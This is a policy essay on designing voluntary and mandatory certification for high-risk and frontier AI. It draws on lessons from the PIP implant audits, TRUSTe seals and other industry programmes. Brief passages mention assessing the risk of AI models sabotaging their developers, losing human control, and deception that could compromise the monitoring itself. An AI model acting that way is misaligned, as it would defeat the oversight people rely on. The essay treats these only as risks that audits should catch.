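According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the law required TÜV to audit PIP's quality system, including a visit to the factory, and examine documents describing the implant's design. TÜV then had to inspect periodically to make sure PIP was following the approved system. The law also allowed TÜV to arrive unannounced, order tests and demand any information it needed.

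TÜV used few of these powers. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The documents and procedures could therefore be in order while the factory used a different gel. Hielard and Taix (2018) reported that the industrial gel was cheaper and more dangerous than medical gel. The implants were also prone to rupture.

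PIP's accounts contained a strong clue to the fraud. According to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP had bought too little approved gel for the implants it was producing, and none at all in 2004. PIP had not hidden these figures, and the auditors had access to the accounts. In a related case, a French appeal court found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the inconsistencies during its November 2004 audit. The French authorities did not uncover the fraud until 2010.

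An AI assessor could look for similar clues in records that a developer keeps for other reasons. A developer might write a convincing report about a large set of safety tests it never ran, but its computing bills would probably not include the cost of running them.

### Whether injured patients can sue the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court said that TÜV's contract was with PIP, that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion. It also worried that letting outsiders rely on the contract would expose certifiers to unlimited liability.

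Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court to interpret the law, and in 2017 the EU court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to deal with it. The EU court also said, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of certification was to protect patients. It left each country to decide under its own law when patients could claim compensation.

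Under this rule, a certifier that never opens the accounts is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. The French court partly closed this gap by treating accounts the auditors could have read as sufficient reason for a surprise visit.

A court in Toulon held TÜV and its French sister company liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, and the Cour de cassation ordered a new trial in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court held TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer objected that the decision contradicted both the EU court and a recent ruling by the Versailles appeal court, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

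In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, but it also sent parts of the cases back to lower courts. One appeal court had ruled that TÜV had no duty to make a surprise visit before September 2006, despite the earlier clue in the accounts. Another had blamed TÜV for certification dating back to April 2001, although the Cour de cassation pointed out that the fraud had not yet begun then.

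Liability gives a certifier a reason to audit more carefully, but a weaker one if judgment comes more than ten years after a careless audit. Liability may also be a weaker incentive for voluntary AI certification. The EU court was able to rely on a law that used certification to protect patients, but someone harmed by an AI system with a private certificate might first have to persuade a court that the certifier owed them any duty.

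A more direct response to PIP is to require the checks that TÜV skipped. The European Commission later recommended how notified bodies should carry out unannounced audits, noting that there was no established practice for them. An AI scheme could write into its contracts the right to make similar visits, read financial records and test the version customers are using.

### The UK's plan for qualified assessors

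In 2025 and 2026, governments and campaigners considered who should be allowed to assess AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which includes audits, testing and other ways of checking AI, and says the quality of their work is unclear. The government looked at three ways to improve that quality but left certification of AI products themselves out of scope.

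| Option | What someone would check | The government's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The skills and knowledge of individual assessors | It depends on training and qualifications that are still developing |
| Certification of processes | A particular method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and experts don't yet agree on the best methods |
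| Accreditation of firms | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

The government chose the professional route. It planned a group of professional bodies and other organisations that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information they need from clients. A certificate or register for individuals would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assessment.

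Putting competence first makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of competent people. An assessor who doesn't understand machine learning won't find a hidden fault, however independent they are. But it does little about the conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors already had the required degrees and still filed false reports. A code of ethics might help if assessors could lose their livelihood for breaking it, but a voluntary code is a weak start.

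Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance or knew it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management skills, but they disagreed about who should certify them, and some doubted that certification would make assessments much better. Groves and colleagues also define "third party" more strictly than most certifiers do, classing an assessor who has a contract with the company being assessed as a "second party". By this definition, most of the AI certificates that companies can buy today don't involve a third party.

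The UK roadmap is stronger on access to information. It acknowledges that clients may refuse to share training data or model details for fear of losing commercial secrets. One possible solution is a secure computing environment where assessors can run tests without taking the model or data away. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It could give an honest assessor much better evidence, whoever pays the fee.

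### Qualification rules and the firms that would benefit

The auditing firm Schellman also wants clearer rules for assessors. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), criticises the White House accord in *Schellman CEO* for leaving "independent" undefined. She calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of assessors' work. She also wants each report to state what the assessor examined and what they left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow test for approval of the whole system.

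Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from rules that make them more valuable or keep out competitors. It also audits for AIUC-1, part of a joint offering that Desai praises in the article. Her criticism of the accord is still correct. But the rules might favour experience in auditing companies' controls over the ability to break into a model or find a hidden bias, which would suit established auditing firms better than small groups of researchers. Desai does say that technical evaluators and auditors each have skills that the other lacks.

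Disclosing conflicts of interest is a useful but modest remedy. Regulators, auditors and plants in Gujarat all knew that the plants hired and paid their auditors, and all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The reports improved after the researchers changed how the auditors were hired and paid.

### Who would assign and fund AI assessments

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Assigning auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did, would stop developers from shopping for a friendly one. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse could also commission re-checks as part of its oversight of auditing firms.

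The Federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse would have the same problem, since officials could steer a politically favoured company towards a lenient auditor. Using software to assign qualified auditors at random, as Gujarat does, would leave officials less room to interfere, although they could still influence which auditors get accredited.

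An independent auditor can also be thorough but examine the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessments may miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

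To avoid these failures, someone other than the developer needs a say in what the assessment covers. Otherwise, the developer could leave out harms it would rather not know about. For a recruitment program, the scheme might ask job applicants and employment lawyers which harms to test for before it assigns the assessor.

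## Which companies join and which stay out

Even an excellent assessor can examine only the companies that apply for a voluntary certificate. A company that expects to fail can stay away, and so can a careful one that sees no benefit in paying. The programmes in older industries gave companies very different reasons to join.

| Programme | What it covers | Reward for joining | Penalty for failing | Public regulator behind it | Strength of the evidence |
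|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear plants and their training | Insurance cover, and lower premiums for good grades | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Weak: plants improved greatly, but all of them joined |
| IATA's airline audit | How an airline runs its operations | IATA membership, easier deals with partner airlines | Removal from the registry | National aviation authorities | Weak: fewer accidents, partly a selection effect |
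| Joint Commission | Hospitals | A route to Medicare payment | Loss of accreditation, which is rare | CMS and state agencies | Good evidence that surveys miss serious problems, little that patients do better than under state inspection |
| FDA precertification pilot | Medical software companies | The prospect of shorter product reviews | None during the pilot | FDA | Very weak: nine volunteers and no data on harm |
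| Health records certification | Software products | Customers who need certified software to get federal payments | Loss of those customers, fraud claims for cheating | ONC | Good evidence of some cheating, little on patient safety |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Trade association membership, a better reputation for the industry | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2013 | None directly | Fairly good that it did little for pollution, weaker that it reduced accidents |
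| OHSAS 18001 | Safety management at a workplace | Proof for customers, fewer costly injuries | Loss of the certificate | None directly | Mixed: fewer injuries in the United States, no clear gain after certification in Denmark |

Most of the strong rewards came from outside the programme, for example from an insurer or the government. Strong rewards attract many companies to a programme, but they also give those companies more reason to cheat, as the settlements over health records suggest.

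### When joining pays

A company that cares only about money applies for a certificate if:

reward > fee + cost of meeting the standard

The reward is everything the company gains from the certificate, such as extra sales or cheaper insurance. Only work that the company would not have done anyway counts against the reward, and a company that is already careful has less of this work to do.

Suppose 100 vendors sell triage programs to hospitals, and a certificate costs $30,000. Sixty are careful and would need to spend another $50,000 to meet a strict standard. The other 40 are careless and would need to spend $400,000, because they have done hardly any proper testing.

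| Standard | Reward | Total cost if careful | Total cost if careless | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $150,000 | $80,000 | $430,000 | The 60 careful vendors |
| Lax | $150,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | All 100 |
| Strict | $70,000 | $80,000 | $430,000 | Nobody |

Without certificates, a hospital that picks a vendor at random has a 60% chance of getting a careful one. With the strict standard and a reward of $150,000, every certified vendor is careful. With the lax standard, which costs careful vendors $10,000 to meet and careless ones $60,000, only 60% of certified vendors are careful, so the certificate doesn't help hospitals choose. But the certifier collects $3 million in fees under the lax standard and $1.8 million under the strict one, so it has a reason to prefer the lax standard.

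No vendor joins the strict standard when the reward is only $70,000. The careful vendors would return if the fee were below $20,000 or if more hospitals asked for the certificate.

Even when the strict standard works, it mostly separates vendors by how careful they already are. The 40 careless vendors stay out and change nothing, though their products probably need the most improvement. Bringing them in would take a reward of more than $430,000. All 100 vendors would then be certified, as they are under the lax standard, but they would have met a demanding one. Membership numbers alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a programme is excellent or useless.

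The analysis so far has assumed that the certificate is worth the same to every vendor, but a careful vendor may already have a good reputation and gain little from it, while an unknown or distrusted one gains a lot. If the lax certificate is worth $35,000 to careful vendors and $150,000 to careless ones, the careful vendors stay out and the careless ones join. This is called adverse selection, and it means that a vendor with the certificate is more likely to be careless than one without it.

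### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Something like this seems to have happened with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

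| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

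TRUSTe's certified sites still did significantly worse when Edelman looked separately at sites with forms or downloads. Edelman checked this because sites that want a seal might be more complicated, with more forms and downloads that could fail the tests.

A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe had different standards. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or stop it from bundling advertising software with a download, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study therefore doesn't show that TRUSTe applied its rules badly. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. If so, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe had followed its rules.

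TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings when an early version of the study appeared. It said about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, since a certifier can reject the worst applicants and still attract a below-average group. TRUSTe's checks after certification look weak. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change.

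Buyers should eventually stop valuing a bad certificate, but this can take years. TRUSTe's first members included well-known companies with good reputations, which may have made the seal attractive to less trustworthy ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 sites a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main comparison because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by how their sites behaved later.

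BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Bureau, which made its own checks, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its sites were bad, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, but three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its fees were similar to TRUSTe's, so price probably doesn't explain why so few sites joined.

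### Expulsion and free riders

Voluntary programmes can avoid adverse selection. In a study of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper, Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined four trade association programmes. The more polluting companies tended to join at least one programme, while the cleaner ones tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the explanation makes sense, because a company that expects to lose its certificate has less reason to pay for one.

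Expulsion does nothing about companies that never join. If a programme improves a whole industry's reputation, these companies benefit without taking part. A trade association can also lose members if its code is too demanding, and Nash points out that companies benefit from its lobbying even if they don't belong. Nash thinks this is why associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox suggests that large companies such as Dow and DuPont tolerated free riders in Responsible Care because they had the most to gain from improving the industry's reputation.

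Some careful companies also stay out, perhaps because they have a better system of their own or don't want to be associated with a programme's worse members. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an uncertified AI vendor is careless, especially when certificates are new and few vendors have them.

A company can also join with only part of its business, as AIUC-1 allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit might cover a developer's best-known or best-behaved system and miss a more dangerous one. A developer may have research models, versions with different safeguards for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product.

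The same paper notes that assessors might also be selective, sensibly turning down the riskiest systems because they could face liability out of proportion to their fees. If so, the developers that most need an assessment could have the most trouble getting one.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose each careless triage vendor causes $1 million of expected harm to patients and never has to pay for it. Meeting the strict standard would prevent this harm at a total cost of $430,000, for a net benefit of $570,000. The improvement would be worth making even if it prevented only half the harm. But the vendor gains only $150,000 from the certificate, so it stays out. Across the 40 careless vendors, society loses $22.8 million in net benefit.

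Better information for buyers might not solve this problem. The vendor needs another $280,000 of incentive to join, and hospitals will provide it only if they care enough about the harm. If courts made the vendor pay for more than 28% of the harm it caused, joining would be cheaper than staying out. The liability protection that California dropped from SB 813 would also have made a certificate more valuable, but partly by giving certified companies less reason to prevent harm they could still cause.

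Large buyers can sometimes put enough pressure on suppliers to make them join. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes how business customers began requiring independent security reports from their suppliers, which made a voluntary framework effectively mandatory without a new law. It argues that AI certification could spread the same way. This is plausible for risks that worry the buyer. A bank loses money if an AI agent leaks its data, so it has good reason to ask about security. It has less reason to ask whether its recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants, unless it expects a lawsuit or bad publicity.

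*From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that market incentives will probably lead developers of the most capable general-purpose models to spend too little on safety, because they don't bear all the costs that their models impose on others. Competition can make this worse. A developer may take risks that it would otherwise avoid if it expects that whichever company reaches some capability first will win the whole market.

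### The argument for voluntary schemes first

The main argument for starting with voluntary schemes is that a good law needs tests, standards and skilled assessors, which someone has to develop. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that voluntary certification can help develop them and set a baseline for later rules. European product law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s, with standards bodies supplying the technical details. The paper also warns that regulating too early could lock in poor methods, burden safety research and strengthen established companies. Even so, according to the paper, self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient for frontier models.

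In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar argues that voluntary frameworks adapt faster than regulation and deal with risks better. She wants American companies to hire more AI developers and engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers.

The history of hospital inspection supports part of this argument. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it could draw on nearly 50 years of private hospital inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise accepts INPO's accreditation of training, so it doesn't have to run its own system. The FDA's pilot may be the best example, because it showed the agency that appraising a company couldn't replace many product reviews, and it did so before any patient's safety depended on the idea.

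AI assessors have also learned from companies that volunteered. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. But in December 2025 only a few developers were taking part, and most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The paper describes pressure from customers, investors and insurers as a useful stopgap that will eventually reach its limits.

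These examples suggest that voluntary schemes can produce expertise, but they are weaker evidence that such schemes can control the worst companies. A voluntary scheme can also delay the law it is meant to prepare for. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, endorsed privacy seals such as TRUSTe's as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped found TRUSTe, told the FTC the same year that strict self-regulation was no longer the right approach. Edelman's results suggest that the Foundation had good reason to worry.

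### The argument for binding tests

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. For systems that could seriously harm people's rights or safety, this would sometimes mean mandatory certification, and sometimes checks both before and after release. A chapter of the report, NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), advised against relying entirely on voluntary good practice and recommended basing requirements on the risk.

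The same chapter describes how existing law can give voluntary promises some force. Over 20 years the FTC had brought dozens of cases over privacy and data security, including some against companies that hadn't done what they publicly claimed. The FTC could presumably treat a false claim about AI safety the same way. But such enforcement works best against companies that have made a specific claim, so it gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

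Anthropic's position has changed as its models have become more powerful. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, Anthropic expected in 2024 that some form of outside testing would become a legal requirement, but wanted to try a system first to learn what worked. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had previously favoured transparency laws because nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how to test for them. He thinks the evidence is now clear, particularly since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could affect cybersecurity.

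Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This body could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

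The Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports giving regulators the power to order a shutdown, because its reactors kept running despite INPO's warnings until the regulator ordered them to stop. Responsible Care also supports binding rules, since years of voluntary effort did little to reduce its members' pollution.

Early evidence from AI developers fits this pattern. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies choose visible signals of responsibility over real safety work when the signals are cheaper and enforcement is weak. It cites 2025 research that found many AI companies had only partly met their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. This is consistent with the model, but companies might also have fallen short because the commitments were vague or harder to meet than they expected.

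A legal requirement does not by itself make a test reliable. Certification was compulsory for PIP's breast implants and for the 737 MAX, and auditors in Gujarat falsified audits that factories were required to have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules on similar grounds. The proposal is much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks or who would assess them, and most of what the proposed system needs doesn't exist yet. If a law requires more audits than competent assessors can do, some assessors will skip necessary checks.

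Developers that ask for regulation may also benefit from it. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. A rich company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a start-up can. The computing-power threshold would exempt most small developers but, like the White House accord, would leave out many makers of recruitment and triage software. NTIA's recommendation was broader in this respect because it was based on how people use a system.

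The case for mandatory certification is stronger when the people at risk have little influence over the developer. A hospital that buys a bad triage program can be sued by injured patients, so it has a reason to demand a certificate. An employer loses much less when software rejects a good applicant, and the applicant can't choose different software. Pressure from buyers is even weaker when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because almost none of the potential victims deal with the developer. One developer that stays out could also cause a disaster even if all the others join. A voluntary scheme can help develop tests for such risks, but it can't require the most dangerous developer to take the tests.

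## How a voluntary programme for high-risk AI could be built

The designers of a voluntary programme for high-risk AI have to decide what the certificate covers, who writes the standard, what the assessor may see, and what happens after an update or an accident. Stricter rules make a certificate more informative but also more expensive, so fewer companies apply.

### The published designs

In 2021 Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals and rated each type for how practical it was and how accurate its certificates were likely to be. Self-certification of AI systems was the easiest to run but scored low on accuracy. Certification of systems or organisations by an outside body was harder to run but more accurate. Certificates for individuals scored badly, partly because knowledge of AI methods soon goes out of date. These ratings were judgments, since hardly any AI certificates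 existed. Malta's demanding programme required most systems to have an activity log stored in Malta and a software "harness" to handle specified failures, and nobody had applied by May 2021.

A working group convened by the University of Toronto and two partners identified lack of demand as a central concern. Its report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), argues that certifiers won't invest until they expect customers. It recommends that governments favour certified AI in their own purchases, and suggests that even informal notice of this a year or two ahead would help. It also argues that governments should set the objectives, because standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide what society should require of AI.

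The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. CDEI suggests that voluntary certificates for fairness could work alongside compulsory rules on safety. But buyers have little reason to demand fairness on behalf of, say, rejected job applicants, so a voluntary scheme may be weakest on fairness.

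*Frontier AI Auditing* covers companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which grade how thoroughly an auditor has examined a company. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since the auditor could examine it thoroughly and conclude that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
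|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, anything hidden | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also test logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
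| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Some contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including AIUC and Fathom. The lead author's institute, AVERI, plans pilot audits but does not aim to be the auditor, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

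These designs suit different problems. A frontier developer might hide a dangerous model from its auditors, which justifies giving them years of access to the whole company. The main danger with a hospital's triage program is mistakes that nobody has measured, and a few months of good testing could reveal many of them.

### What the certificate covers and who writes the standard

An organisation certificate is the cheapest choice for a company with many products, because one assessment covers them all. A product certificate gives buyers more relevant evidence but needs a separate assessment for each product. A certificate for one system in one setting, such as a triage program at a particular hospital, is the most informative and the most expensive. The Schwartz Reisman Institute proposes joint certificates that cover both the product and the way its maker manages risk. For high-risk AI,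 a sensible version would test the product fully once, reuse any recent assessment of the company, and add a short check at each site.

The certification result can be pass-or-fail or a grade. Grades reward vendors that exceed the minimum, but they give assessors more to disagree about, and a vendor with the lowest grade can still advertise its certification. A scheme could instead set a pass mark for each danger and publish the measured error rates. A hospital could then compare a program that misses 0.4% of urgent patients with one that misses 0.9%.

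Levy and Perl propose a sensible division of work for the standard. A public authority would decide how many missed patients are acceptable, and technical experts would decide how to measure the misses, since they can revise the tests more quickly.

Standards also become outdated. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert body, a research budget, and "sunset" clauses that end a programme unless someone updates its criteria. A sunset clause gives the experts a useful deadline, but vendors would suffer if the experts missed it, as Europe's standards bodies have missed theirs. Existing certificates should therefore remain valid until their normal expiry date unless the old standard has a dangerous gap.

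### Access, secrets and publication

Vendors have good reasons to protect their code, training data and customers' records. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work at the vendor's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different secrets. Vendors should not be able to watch the tests, since they could train their next model on them. If a vendor refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. An independent mediator should settle disputes quickly.

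For most triage or recruitment software, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an assessment, because the assessor can usually do its work without taking away a copy of the model. It mainly needs to run the finished program, read the complaints and unfavourable test results, and talk to the engineers.

The company's board should receive the full report, and the public should get a summary that the assessor confirms is fair. Hospitals need more than the summary, and could be allowed to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, as airlines can with IATA's audits. A public register should list current, restricted and withdrawn certificates. Naming every applicant that fails would discourage vendors from applying, so the scheme could publish the number of refusals and name only those vendors whose product is already in use and dangerous.

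### How long it lasts and which changes end it

The EU AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four for the high-risk uses it lists, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. CDEI concluded from cybersecurity that more detailed certificates may need to expire sooner. A certificate that gives a precise error rate for frequently updated software should probably last no more than two years, and should end sooner if the software changes enough.

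It is hard to define how much a system must change before it needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives the examples of a new intended purpose and a new operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance. But if a system continues to learn in use, its provider can describe expected changes in advance, and these don't require a new assessment.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical software. The FDA (2024) explained that a manufacturer uses a "predetermined change control plan" to describe the changes it expects to make and how it will develop, test and introduce them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) wrote in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though other changes still need one.

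Such plans prevent much pointless reassessment, but vendors have a reason to write them as broadly as possible. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives several borderline cases from recruitment. A vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside its program with a newer version, which could change the program's accuracy. An employer might retrain the program on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups. The employer could also lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which changes the risk without changing the code. A certifier should therefore reject a plan as vague as "improve the model", and the certificate should state whether customers may retrain the program and which settings they may alter.

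CERRE also describes a hospital where four AI systems pass information to each other. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it on newer patients, within its approved plan, and makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system has not been changed, but the estimates it receives now have a different meaning, so it may miss patients who are deteriorating. To prevent this, the certificate should list the systems that rely on the certified system's output, and the vendor should warn their operators before every update.

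### Incidents, suspension and appeal

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes four grounds for suspending or revoking a certificate: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new limits set by a regulator. It also proposes publishing each decision electronically so that operators, insurers and regulators all see the same status.

If every reported accident led to suspension, vendors and hospitals would have a reason to hide them. A better rule is to investigate every serious incident, suspend the certificate only if the investigation finds a continuing danger, and punish concealment severely. Sudden suspension can also harm patients if a hospital depends on the software, so the certifier needs to be able to restrict a certificate to safer uses.

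EU law lets notified bodies restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate. They must act proportionately, give reasons and allow an appeal, and the provider can keep its certificate by correcting the problem before a deadline. In a voluntary scheme, an urgent safety restriction should stay in force during the appeal, because a vendor could otherwise gain months of sales by appealing. Patients and staff also need a way to complain about a certifier. CDEI notes that removing a poor certifier can improve the whole system.

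### What companies get in return

Public purchasing is probably the best reward to begin with. It creates demand without changing anyone's legal rights, and a government can favour certified products before it requires them. techUK, a British technology trade association, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers are also taking AI assurance into account when deciding on cover. Insurers can offer lower premiums, but they have little reason to care about harms that rarely lead to a claim.

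Deemed status is a stronger reward. It makes sense only after the government has checked that certificates match the results of its own inspections, and the government should keep repeating some of those inspections.

A broad safe harbour is the riskiest option because it could protect vendors from lawsuits without making anyone safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits. It says the case for protection is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a system and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it. It also supports limited protection for good-faith auditors, as long as either the auditor or the developer can still be held liable. A triage program's mistakes are the vendor's responsibility, so a certificate should at most count as evidence of careful testing.

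Even with a good reward, small vendors may find the process too expensive. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

### An example: software that ranks emergency patients

Suppose a vendor sells 40 hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the vendor updates it every quarter. The numbers that follow are invented. Each hospital sees 150 emergency patients a day, and one in 20 is urgent, meaning that an hour's delay could cause death or lasting injury.

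The program's stated use is to place adults who arrive at an emergency department in one of five urgency levels, using their age, vital signs and the nurse's notes. A nurse checks every result and makes the decision. The program may not rank children or pregnant patients, handle telephone calls or decide whom to send home.

A "serious miss" is an urgent patient whom the program places in one of the two lowest levels. The public authority sets three limits:

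- The program must miss fewer than 1% of urgent patients overall.
- It must miss fewer than 3% in each of several groups, including people over 75 and people who need an interpreter.
- It must place no more than 20% of non-urgent patients in the top two levels. Without this limit, the vendor could avoid every miss by calling everyone urgent.

The assessor, whom the scheme assigns and pays, tests the program on past records from ten hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The test set needs about 34,000 patients to include 1,700 urgent ones. Emergency doctors decide which patients were urgent without seeing the program's rankings. The program passes the first limit if it makes no more than ten serious misses among the 1,700 urgent patients, which gives 95% confidence that its true rate of serious misses is below 1%. A program with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about a quarter of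 the time, so the vendor has a reason to do better than the limit. For each group, the test requires 350 urgent patients and allows no more than five misses, so the assessor may have to collect extra records.

### The hospital trial and the certificate

The program then runs in three hospitals for eight weeks without showing nurses its results. It ranks about 25,000 patients, including 1,260 urgent ones. The assessor learns whether the hospitals' computers send the right data and how often nurses make serious misses on their own. A program that misses 0.9% of urgent patients could save lives if nurses miss 2%, but it could make care worse if they miss only 0.3%.

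The nurses then see the rankings for another eight weeks. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee fast automated decisions tend to trust the machine too much. The assessor therefore also gives the nurses simulated patients with wrong rankings and counts how many of the errors they correct.

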